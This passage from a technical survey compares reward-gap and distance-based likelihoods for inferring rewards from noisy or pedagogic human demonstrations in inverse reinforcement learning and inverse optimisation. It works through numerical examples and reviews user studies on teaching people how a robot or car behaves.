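An infinite distance gives probability zero under either rule, so the strategy measure produces one model and the other two produce two each. The rule for perfect demonstrators is the reward gap with τ = 0. All three coffee trajectories pass the laptop on the same side, so if the side defines the strategy, none of them is evidence for either person. In Huang and colleagues' user study, the Euclidean cut-off was the most useful model for teaching people.

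The reward gap is a distance only in a loose sense, since it compares rewards. From here on, "distance" means physical distance between trajectories.

### Movement error and least squares

A simple model of movement leads to a distance likelihood. Suppose the person plans the best trajectory perfectly, and at each recorded moment the hand or the camera adds an error:

sₜ = s\*ₜ(θ) + eₜ

Each coordinate of eₜ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the densities for all T moments and taking the logarithm gives

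log P(ξ | θ) = −(1/2σ²) Σ ‖sₜ − s\*ₜ(θ)‖² − Tk log(σ√(2π))

where k is the number of coordinates. The last term doesn't contain θ, because a normal curve keeps its shape wherever its centre lies. The most likely θ is therefore the one whose best trajectory has the smallest sum of squared distances from the recording. The learner needs no sum over a choice set, which is a considerable saving. If the hand shakes more on some routes than on others, however, σ depends on θ and the last term has to stay in.

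The assumption of independent errors is doubtful too, since a hand that has drifted to the left is usually still on the left a moment later. With σ = 10 cm, one state recorded 20 cm off lowers the log likelihood by 2. If a camera records the same swing in ten frames, the log likelihood falls by 20, although the person was bumped only once. Huang and colleagues' measure averages over moments, so the frame rate hardly affects it. It also grows with the distance rather than its square, so a brief, large swing has less influence.

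Control theorists fit rewards by least squares in a method they call two-level, or bilevel, inverse optimal control. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, describe the version that Mombaur and colleagues developed to give humanoid robots humanlike walking paths. The lower level solves the planning problem for a candidate set of weights. The upper level computes the squared error between the planned trajectory and a motion-capture recording, then proposes new weights using a derivative-free search. The two levels alternate until the error stops falling. The objective contains no probabilities, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising the Gaussian likelihood above if every recorded quantity has the same error variance.

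The lower level predicts a complete trajectory, so the upper level can work with a partial recording by comparing only the recorded parts. A camera might record the cup's position but not its speed. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) counts this flexibility as a key benefit of two-level methods. The recording can also be wrong about where the cup started, in which case the robot plans from the wrong place and may mistake the offset for a preference. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (2020) deals with this by treating the true starting state as another unknown, normally distributed around the measured one, and estimating it together with the reward.

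### A recording that divides the two families

Suppose the robot uses one recorded trajectory to compare two candidate rewards, A and B. Under A, the best trajectory is close to the recorded one but earns much more reward. Under B, the best trajectory is far from the recorded one but earns only slightly more.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best path | 0.2 m | 1 m |
| Reward gap | 3 | 0.2 |
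| exp(−gap), with λ = 1 | 0.050 | 0.819 |
| exp(−5 × distance), with λ = 5 per metre | 0.368 | 0.007 |

The reward gap favours B by a factor of exp(2.8), or about 16 to 1, while distance favours A by a factor of exp(4), or about 55 to 1. A robot that started with even odds would end up 94% sure of B using the reward gap and 98% sure of A using distance. Changing λ makes either result stronger or weaker but never reverses it.

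Such a conflict arises when reward falls steeply around one best path and gently around the other. A might describe someone moving the cup between a laptop and a vase, where straying 20 cm loses a lot of reward. B might describe someone crossing an open part of the table, where straying a metre loses little. If the person's hand often strays by 20 cm but almost never by a metre, A is the better explanation. If the hand is steady and the person seldom gives up much reward when choosing a route, B is better because it implies only a small loss.

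### The reward gap and the Boltzmann model

Write g(ξ; θ) for the reward gap. Then

exp(−λg(ξ; θ)) = exp(λR(ξ; θ)) / exp(λR(ξ\*(θ); θ))

For a fixed θ, the denominator is the same for every trajectory, so dividing by the sum over all trajectories cancels it and leaves the Boltzmann model with β = λ. The equivalence that Huang and colleagues found between noisy demonstrators and imprecise observers depends on this step.

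The equivalence holds across trajectories, but inference compares one θ with another, and the denominator changes with θ. If P(ξ | θ) is the Boltzmann probability, then

exp(−λg(ξ; θ)) = P(ξ | θ) × W(θ), where W(θ) = Σ exp(−λg(ξ′; θ))

W(θ) is roughly the number of good trajectories under θ. The best trajectory adds 1, and each of the others adds a fraction that shrinks as its gap from the best grows. Leaving W(θ) out of the likelihood therefore favours rewards under which many trajectories are nearly as good as the best.

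The all-zero reward is the extreme case because its unnormalised score is always 1, the highest possible. Even after ten wide trips, the careful reward cannot score higher, and after a single slip it scores lower. With the normaliser and β = 0.1, the same ten trips favour the careful reward by about 15,600 to 1.

Huang and colleagues did not normalise their scores in the experiments, and they report that normalising made very little difference. They found this for their own driving scenes and candidate rewards, and there is no algebraic reason to expect it elsewhere.

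Including the normaliser can even reverse which of A and B the reward gap favours. Suppose the gap grows with the square of the sideways distance x in metres. To match the table, it must be 75x² under A and 0.2x² under B. If the path can shift sideways by any amount, the sum W becomes an integral, which equals √(π/75), or 0.20, for A and √(π/0.2), or 3.96, for B. The integral is about 19 times as large for B because more of the alternative paths are nearly as good as the best one. Dividing by the integrals turns B's lead of 16 to 1 into a lead of 1.2 to 1 for A. If the path can shift in two independent directions, the factor of 19 becomes 375, and A leads by 23 to 1. Under these assumptions, the two families disagreed almost entirely because the normaliser was missing.

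The two families coincide exactly when the reward gap equals the squared distance times a constant that is the same for every θ. The Boltzmann model is then a normal distribution around the best trajectory, and either β or σ can express its spread. In most problems the steepness of the reward varies with θ, and the Boltzmann model predicts larger errors where the reward is flatter.

### The same dispute in inverse optimisation

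Operations researchers have argued over the same choice between reward gap and distance in inverse optimisation, which infers the objective behind decisions such as a homeowner's thermostat settings. They usually minimise a loss instead of maximising a likelihood. The suboptimality loss is the gap in reward between the observed decision and an optimal one. The distance loss, also called the predictability loss, is the squared distance from the observed decision to the nearest optimal one.

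Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, give a statistical argument for minimising distance. They assume that each recorded decision is an optimal decision plus an error that averages zero, has finite variance and does not depend on the circumstances. They also assume that different parameters lead to different decisions in at least some circumstances, and that ties between optimal decisions are rare. Under these and some technical conditions, minimising the distance loss is consistent, meaning that the estimate converges to the true parameters as the data grow. They also prove that two faster methods, which minimise violations of the mathematical conditions for optimality, are inconsistent. They attribute this inconsistency to measuring error by suboptimality when the noise acts on the decision itself.

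A small example shows how the bias arises. Let the reward for a clearance of x cm be x − θx²/2, so that the best clearance is c = 1/θ and the reward gap is (x − c)²/(2c). The person's best clearance is 20 cm, and the camera adds errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 15 cm. Over many recordings, the average gap for a candidate c is

[(20 − c)² + 15²] / (2c)

The reward gap is 5.6 at the true value, c = 20, but reaches its minimum of 5.0 at c = √(20² + 15²) = 25. A learner that minimises the gap therefore estimates c as 25 cm, and more data makes this estimate more certain without correcting it. The error arises because the reward is flatter for larger c, so the same camera errors produce a smaller gap there. Least squares estimates c as the average recording, which is the correct 20 cm.

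Restoring the normaliser helps only if the Boltzmann model has the right spread. In this example the model implies an error variance of c/β, which matches the camera's when β = 0.089, and the learner then finds 20 cm. If β is twice as large, the learner's estimate is about 22 cm.

Noisy recordings can also make the reward gap negative. If the camera shows the cup cutting through a corner of the laptop, the recorded path is shorter than any possible path and may seem to earn more reward than the best possible one. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) extends both losses to problems where the learner doesn't know which decisions are possible. Its suboptimality loss penalises impossible decisions separately from poor ones.

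### The case for the reward gap

Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, agree that the distance loss best captures the aim of predicting decisions, but propose the suboptimality loss because it is far easier to minimise. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · f(ξ), this loss is the largest value of θ · f(ξ′) over all trajectories ξ′, minus the value for the observed trajectory ξ. The maximum of a set of linear functions is convex, so the loss is convex in θ and every local minimum is a global one.

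The distance loss has no such guarantee. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In the problem they use for the proof, planning is easy because the best decision is the product of three parameters, but it is hard to find parameters whose products fit a three-dimensional table of numbers.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also prove a link between the two losses. If the reward curves downwards around its best decision with a curvature of at least γ, then

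reward gap ≥ (γ/2) × squared distance

A learner with a small gap on new decisions is then also close to them in distance. For A, with a curvature of 150 per square metre, a gap of 3 guarantees that the best path is within 0.2 m. For B, with a curvature of 0.4, even a gap of 0.2 guarantees only that it is within 1 m. When the reward is linear in the decision, γ is zero and the inequality gives no bound on the distance. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) lists as an open question whether minimising the suboptimality loss controls the error in decisions, and proposes another loss that is easy to compute and has a guarantee. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) extends the comparison to games with several players. In games with quadratic payoffs, the relation between the two losses depends on how the players' choices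 affect one another.

The case for the reward gap is strongest when people choose badly but carry out their choice accurately. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues model such a person as accepting any decision within δ of the best, and replace the gap g with max(g − δ, 0), which is zero for every acceptable decision. This is the cut-off rule on the reward gap with τ = δ, except that larger gaps incur a penalty instead of ruling out the candidate reward function. The learner should predict the best decision if the error comes from the camera, but decisions that fall short of the best if the person settles for less.

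Errors of choice can break the condition that Aswani and colleagues rely on. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) shows that when the reward is linear and has a single best decision, the errors of a person who picks only among possible decisions cannot average zero. Every other possible decision is worse, so errors bring the person's average reward below the best. Because the reward is linear, the average decision has this same lower reward, so it must differ from the best decision.

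Suppose a hurried person's best path grazes the edge of the laptop. The cup cannot pass through the laptop, so every error adds clearance. If each centimetre of clearance reduces the reward by 2 units and choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, the average clearance is 5 cm. A least-squares fit gives 5 cm as the person's preferred clearance, while fitting the Boltzmann likelihood recovers the true penalty of 2 units per centimetre.

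| Source of the errors | Least-squares distance | Reward gap without a normaliser | Boltzmann model with a normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or camera, averaging zero | Consistent if the data can identify θ | Biased in general | Biased unless its spread matches the errors |
| Choices that follow the Boltzmann formula | Biased unless the errors average zero around the best trajectory | Biased in general | Consistent if β is known and the data can identify θ |

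Even when least squares converges on the right decision, the estimated reward may not converge. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* studies linear problems in which the possible decisions form a shape with flat sides and the best decision is a corner. Many rewards make a given corner the best decision, but far fewer do so for a point on an adjacent side. For a square corner and normal noise that is equal in all directions, the estimated decision is exactly at the corner in only a quarter of data sets, however large they are. In the rest it is on a side, possibly very close to the corner, and the learner wrongly rules out most of the rewards that fit the true decision.

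More recent work has not settled the matter for noisy behaviour. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports two bounds on how quickly inverse optimisation improves with data. Kitaoka (2025) showed that the expected suboptimality is at most of order √(d/N), where d here is the number of weights and N the number of observations. Fatemi and colleagues (2026) showed that the probability that the true best decision is not best under the learned weights is at most of order d/N. Both results assume that the observed agent acts optimally.

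The suboptimality loss is zero when the reward is all zeros, so researchers who keep this loss still have to exclude that reward. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) rescales the fitted parameters to a fixed size. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) choose a reward near the centre of the set of rewards that fit the data. For data that no single reward explains, they relax this approach into an "augmented" suboptimality loss. The maximum margin planning method of Ratliff and colleagues, which Johnson and colleagues describe, looks for weights that give the observed trajectory a higher reward than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the alternative's distance from it. All-zero weights provide no margin, so they no longer fit perfectly.

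### Ties, jumps and units

A distance likelihood depends on θ only through the best trajectory. In the coffee table example, the weights (1.5, 1) and (20, 1) both make the wide trajectory best, so a distance likelihood gives them equal support whatever the person does. The Boltzmann model distinguishes them as soon as the person takes the middle trajectory, whose reward is 10 units below the best under the first weights and 380 below under the second. Distance likelihoods therefore leave all the ambiguity that perfect demonstrations leave, including ambiguity about the scale of the reward. *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) fixes the size of the weight vector for this reason.

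If several trajectories tie for best, the distance loss measures from the nearest one, so the all-zero reward again fits every recording perfectly. A proper likelihood must also include the probability that the person picks each of the tied trajectories. Suppose passing the laptop on the left or the right is equally good under one reward, while only the left is best under another. A recording on the left should count half as much for the first reward, because a person with that reward might have gone right. Measuring to the nearest optimum leaves out this factor of two.

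The best trajectory can also jump when θ changes slightly. If the weight on length is 1 and the weight on clearance is a, the direct trajectory is best for a below 0.5, the middle one for a between 0.5 and 1, and the wide one for a above 1. If the person took the direct trajectory, its distance from the best one jumps from 0 to 20 cm at a = 0.5 and to 40 cm at a = 1. The distance is constant between jumps, so its slope there is zero and can't guide a search for θ. The reward gap between the two trajectories rises continuously from 0 at a = 0.5 and is only 0.2 at a = 0.51.

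A common remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest trajectory whose reward is within ε of the best. Aswani and colleagues prove that this makes the loss continuous when the planning problem is convex, and that the solutions approach those of the original problem as ε shrinks. *A penalty-type method for relaxed inverse optimal control problems* (Mefo Kue, Mehlitz and Raasch, 2026) applies the same relaxation to continuous movements. A drawback is that the loss is also zero for trajectories slightly worse than the best. The relaxation also doesn't help when the options are few and separate. In the coffee table example, setting ε = 0.2 only moves the first jump from a = 0.5 to a = 0.51.

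Limits on movement cause a milder problem. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) notes that when controls have upper and lower bounds, the best trajectory generally has kinks as a function of the parameters. The distance stays continuous at a kink, but methods that rely on derivatives can still go wrong.

The choice of metric and units also matters. Suppose the recorded cup is 0.2 m from its planned position and tilted by 5 degrees. The position error adds 0.04 to the squared distance, while the tilt adds 25 if measured in degrees but only about 0.008 if measured in radians. Huang and colleagues note that state variables with different ranges may need rescaling. The Gaussian model gives a reason to divide each variable by the standard deviation of its error, which requires knowing how accurately people control tilt and position.

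Timing raises a similar question. Suppose a person follows the best path exactly, at 20 cm per second, but one second late. On a straight stretch they are always 20 cm from the plan, but the reward gap is zero because the reward depends only on clearance and length. Whether the delay should count against θ depends on whether the person was aiming for a particular schedule, and the learner has to build that judgement into the metric.

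### Planning for every candidate

Two-level methods are slow because they must find the best trajectory again for each θ they try. Several methods reduce this work for smooth problems. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) replaces the inner planning problem with the equations that any optimal trajectory must satisfy. A single search then adjusts the weights and the trajectory together. On a simulated reaching task with a two-joint arm, this gave the same results as the two-level method about 15 times faster, even with very large amounts of noise.

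Dahmani and colleagues treat least-squares fitting as a geometric problem. Under certain conditions, the best trajectories for different weights form a smooth surface in the space of all trajectories. The recording lies off this surface, and least squares finds the closest point on it. Their method calculates how the best trajectory changes with the weights and uses this to move along the surface towards the recording. On recordings of human arm movements, it was about four times as fast as the two-level method and at least comparably accurate.

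A faster alternative avoids planning altogether. Johnson and colleagues insert the recording into the equations for optimality and choose the weights that come closest to satisfying them. They explicitly assume that the measurements are perfect and the expert is only approximately optimal. Human recordings are often noisy, so this model of error is much less suitable for them than one based on distance from the best trajectory. Bečanović and colleagues report that even a very small amount of noise can make methods of this type return completely different weights, and they conclude that nobody should use them in their current form.

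### Distance inside the reward

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) uses distance in the reward rather than in the likelihood. It defines the reward of a state as −½d², where d is the distance between the state's features and a learned vector θ. The paper measures d either in ordinary flat space or in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with radius. The likelihood is still the Boltzmann model, so a trajectory's probability depends on its reward, not on its distance from the best trajectory.

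Rusu and colleagues also use physical distance to test their models. They fitted the models to visitors' paths through a ceramics gallery and measured how far simulated paths strayed from four held-out recordings. The more strongly curved of their two hyperbolic models had the lowest average error and used 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for a neural network. Distance is used only to score predictions and plays no part in the model's explanation of a visitor's deviations.

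## People as learners and as teachers

When a person is learning from a robot, a likelihood designed for noisy behaviour may still be needed even if the robot never makes mistakes. Suppose the robot carries the coffee and always takes the best trajectory for its reward function. A person who thinks the robot is equally likely to be careful or hurried sees it take the wide trajectory. If the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1 describes how the person reasons, their belief in the careful reward rises to 92%. With β = 0.01, it rises only to 58%. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so β here measures how well the person can tell the best trajectory from a slightly worse one.

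### Noise in the learner or in the demonstrator

The example relies on the equivalence that Huang and colleagues found between noisy demonstrators and imprecise observers. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, use the same equivalence in their model of people observing machines. Their likelihood reflects both the observer's cognitive limits and expectations of the machine.

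The equivalence holds for a single example but can fail when the example repeats. If a noisy demonstrator takes the wide trajectory ten times, the learner has ten separate pieces of evidence, so multiplying the likelihoods is correct. At β = 0.01, the belief in the careful reward then reaches 97%. A perfect robot in an unchanged scene would take the same trajectory every time, so the last nine trips add no evidence about its reward. Repetition helps a person watching the robot only if their errors of judgement differ from one viewing to the next. Otherwise the robot has to show its behaviour in a different scene.

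A person may also decide that none of the rewards they had in mind is right. Sreedharan and colleagues model this as an extra hypothesis with a small prior, under which every behaviour is equally likely. If the robot carries the cup round in circles, the person's belief shifts to that hypothesis. Without it, they would have to settle on either the careful or the hurried reward, whichever fits better, even though both fit badly.

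### Inferring goals from movement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. Their models treat the dot as an agent that receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal and chooses its actions by the Boltzmann formula.

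Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people doubted that it was heading for the goal the gap led to, because it could have taken the shortcut. The same path around a solid wall did not create this doubt. The inference depends on what the dot could have done instead, as a likelihood based on planning predicts.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged in hindsight what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people watched up to four complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings.

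| What the model assumes about the goal | During the movement | In hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One goal, possibly with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a simple heuristic that uses only the latest step, and in the first two experiments it performs almost as well as the best model. The two make similar predictions on most paths. They differ when the latest step is ambiguous but the earlier path is not, and in those cases people used the whole path.

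These correlations are good evidence that people expect roughly efficient action, but weak evidence for any particular likelihood. All four models, including the heuristic, use the Boltzmann formula and differ only in the goals they allow. In these mazes, a dot that strays far from its best path usually also takes extra steps, so a distance likelihood, which Baker and colleagues did not try, might have fitted about as well.

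The fitted values of β are also hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the best value was 2.0 for the model with changing goals but 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal, which could account for changes of direction only as noise. In the hindsight experiment, the best value for the model with changing goals fell to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have led people to expect a more erratic agent, or that the task may have been harder and left people less sure of their own judgements. The ratings cannot distinguish noise that people attribute to the agent from noise in their own reasoning.

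### Teaching people how a car drives

Huang and colleagues compared several likelihoods for human learners by using each one to choose teaching examples. If a likelihood describes people well, the examples chosen with it should teach them well.

The demonstrator was a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Its reward weighed closeness to the other car, acceleration, changes from its initial speed, turning and distance from its goal, and the chosen weights made it not overly cautious. There were 21,216 possible scenes. In most of them the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other car, so its behaviour revealed little. The informative scenes were of three kinds, each with two possible manoeuvres:

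- When merging, the car could go ahead of the other car or behind it.
- With a car in front, it could stay behind or change lanes to pass.
- With a car close behind, it could change lanes or speed up.

The study combined two rules (cut-off and exponential) with three measures (the reward gap, the Euclidean distance and the strategy measure), which gives five distinct approximate learners. Exact inference was a sixth condition.

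For each model, a program simulated a learner with a uniform sample of candidate rewards. It repeatedly found the scene that would most increase the learner's belief in the true reward and added the car's best trajectory there to the lesson, stopping after ten examples or when no further scene helped. This greedy method is near-optimal for the cut-off rule with a uniform prior, because an example rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so showing it later never rules out more new ones. For the exact learner, the program chose one example, from a scene where every other candidate reward had a best trajectory at least slightly different from the car's.

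Huang and colleagues set the tolerance τ and the slope λ without human data. They tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the value that produced the most distinct examples, provided that the examples after the first raised the simulated learner's belief by at least 0.1. The study therefore tested each distance at only one setting, and the reward gap might have produced better examples at another.

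Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and showed each the examples from one model. They excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals, leaving 161. The participants then saw six new scenes with four trajectories each, picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The confidence score was this rating, made negative if they picked wrong.

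The Euclidean distance did best and the reward gap worst. The cut-off and exponential rules did not differ significantly, though the Euclidean cut-off scored highest. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The last three comparisons use follow-up groups.

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Among the three measures of distance | 0.07 |
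| Euclidean cut-off against exact inference | 0.025 |
| Euclidean cut-off against random examples | 0.23 |
| Euclidean cut-off with coverage of manoeuvres against random examples | 0.049 |
| Random examples with coverage against random examples without it | 0.159 |

The p-value of 0.025 overstates the evidence, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models and then tested it on the same participants. The simplest correction, multiplying by five, gives 0.125. That correction is conservative, but the result is still better treated as a reason to test the Euclidean model in a new study than as confirmation of it.

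Even if examples chosen with a Euclidean distance had clearly taught people best, that would not show that people judge by Euclidean distance. Before the user study, Huang and colleagues tried each set of examples on simulated learners of every type, and these examples taught a wide range of learners well. People could therefore have benefited from them whatever likelihood they used. Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a candidate reward in mind if the trajectory looks like what that reward would produce. This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly.

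### Why it mattered which manoeuvres people saw

Huang and colleagues tested the random baseline on a follow-up group, recruiting 33 people and keeping 28. These participants saw eight random scenes, while those taught for exact inference saw one. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much they would teach an exact learner, and used the median one. Exact-inference teaching appeared to do worse than these random examples. The number of examples probably doesn't explain this, since it barely correlated with performance across conditions (r = 0.03).

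Which manoeuvres people had seen mattered more. People who had watched the car merge ahead but never behind did worse on tests of merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. The first group seemed to conclude that the car always merges ahead.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the examples of the manoeuvre in each test. If there were none, they counted examples of the opposite manoeuvre as negative. The count correlated at 0.83 with average confidence scores. They devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data, and correlations between averages tend to be higher than correlations between individuals, so 0.83 is probably too high an estimate of how well the count would predict one person's score. The pattern is still far stronger than any difference between the distance measures.

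This result is also hard to explain if the learner only infers the reward. Such a learner would see the car merge ahead, estimate how it weighs safety against speed, and work out that the same weights favour merging behind when the gap is small. One unlucky example can mislead any Bayesian learner, but here the harm depended on which manoeuvre the lesson left out, and changing the distance or the tolerance would not obviously produce that pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy the car's behaviour, or may use more features than the model includes. People may also predict the manoeuvre first and then choose a trajectory within it.

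Huang and colleagues then changed the teaching program so that, once further examples would barely raise the simulated learner's belief, it added examples of manoeuvres it had not yet shown. They recruited 63 more people and kept 53, who saw either this lesson or random examples that covered every manoeuvre. Only the Euclidean lesson with coverage beat the original random examples, and its p-value of 0.049 is again uncorrected. They report p = 0.07 for the overall effect of coverage, but their test statistic, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to about 0.18. The correlation is therefore better evidence for the importance of coverage than this experiment is.

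Later studies have looked at what people compare an example with. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue that people learn most when a robot does something they did not expect. Their delivery robot loses three times as much reward for crossing mud as for taking a step. After it makes a two-step detour around mud, a person may expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. Showing it drive through mud to avoid a four-step detour corrects that belief.

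Standard algorithms for choosing demonstrations compare the robot's path with paths that differ by one action. Some of these paths make no sense under any reward, such as one that avoids the mud at first and then drives into it. Lee and colleagues modelled people's expectations better by sampling rewards that the person might currently believe in, planning the best path for each, and choosing the demonstration that differed most informatively from those paths. In their user study, this improved people's predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones.

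Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked people to explain their predictions while they learned how two simulated robots behaved. Of 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly talked about rewards, costs and trade-offs, and only two mostly about imitating earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards generally made better predictions. This supports the assumption that people infer rewards, though the groups were very small and people's explanations may not match how they reached their predictions. The finding also fits Huang and colleagues' results if most people try to infer the reward but fall back on familiar behaviour when a manoeuvre is missing.

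Machine learners need varied environments because a single one can leave the reward ambiguous. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that first selects environments that rule out different rewards, then selects feedback within them. Rewards learned this way worked better in new environments than rewards learned from uniformly chosen lessons.

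### Demonstrators who know someone is learning

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) points out that people change their behaviour when they know that a robot is learning from them. A careful person might swing the cup wider than they need to, so that the robot notices they want clearance. The likelihoods described so far treat that extra distance as an error or as evidence of an even stronger preference for clearance.

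Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, give a likelihood for such deliberate teaching. They start with an observer who thinks that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. This observer uses the action form of the Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule to form a posterior, P_obs(θ | ξ). The teacher then favours trajectories that would give the observer a strong belief in the true reward:

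P_show(ξ | θ) = P_obs(θ | ξ)^α / Σ P_obs(θ | ξ′)^α

The sum runs over the trajectories the teacher might show. At α = 0 the teacher picks among them at random, and as α grows the teacher concentrates on the most informative one. Reward affects a trajectory's probability only through what the observer would infer from it, so an inefficient trajectory can be very probable if it is informative. To keep the set of trajectories finite, Ho and colleagues exclude very long trajectories and those that a person simply doing the task would almost never take.

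*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example that makes the effect easy to calculate. A robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes each route with probability one half. Suppose they always take the pavement if the grass is forbidden. With even prior odds, a robot that sees them on the pavement assigns a probability of ½ / (½ + 1), or one third, to the grass being allowed. If it sees them on the grass, it is certain that the grass is allowed.

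A teacher who wants to convey that the grass is allowed therefore compares 1 for the grass with ⅓ for the pavement. The teacher walks on the grass with probability ¾ at α = 1 and 9/10 at α = 2, and always does so in the limit as α → ∞. A robot that expects teaching and sees the teacher take the pavement becomes less confident that the grass is allowed, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were. Its belief falls to 1/5 at α = 1, 1/11 at α = 2 and zero in the limit.

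Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with 60 people each, excluding one person from the first and two from the second. In the first experiment, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half only collected rewards, and the other half earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner learned the goal from watching them. For two of the goals, one route distinguished the goal from the others better than another route did. Participants who were teaching took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other participants, even though reaching the goal already revealed where it was. The teaching participants also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

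In the second experiment, demonstrators moved over coloured tiles, knowing which colours were safe and which lost them points. Participants who were teaching visited more kinds of safe tile and sometimes walked in loops over them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task, and they did not earn significantly fewer points. The teaching model fitted their behaviour better than a planning model did, even when the planning model included noise that could account for the loops.

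Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not model teaching. It learned the rewards more accurately from the people who were teaching. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching without modelling it, although modelling it may help further. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) reports that an algorithm designed for informative demonstrations learns from them more efficiently than a standard one.

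### When the learner misjudges whether it is a lesson

Milli and Dragan study what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. They call a person who just does the task literal and one who teaches pedagogic, and they call a robot literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of person it assumes. If the grass is forbidden and a pedagogic person avoids it, a literal robot assigns a probability of only two thirds to the grass being forbidden, which is too low but still favours the right answer. If the grass is allowed and a literal person happens to take the pavement, a robot that expects perfect teaching becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

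They prove a general ranking for any task in which the person and robot share the same payoff U, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. With the person listed before the robot, it reads:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. Interpreting a teacher literally is therefore never worse than pedagogically interpreting someone who isn't teaching.

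This is a weaker guide to design than it may seem, because the two mismatches involve different people. Suppose the pedagogic robot is 95% accurate with people who teach and 50% accurate with people who don't, while the literal robot is 60% and 55% accurate. These figures satisfy the theorem, yet the pedagogic robot is 35 points more accurate with people who teach and only 5 points less accurate with people who don't. It would be the better choice whenever more than one person in eight teaches. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case.

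Data from real people favour the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment and had each robot guess which of the eight possible reward functions was true. In their model, a pedagogic person earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus at each step for raising the literal robot's belief in the true reward. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant.

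Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better description for only 70% of the people who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

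An obvious remedy is for the robot to infer how each person teaches. In the simulations in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a robot learned the reward more accurately when it estimated the teaching strategy together with the reward. The remedy is less certain with real demonstrations. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted people's actions much better than either model alone, but the robot's estimates of the reward did not improve.

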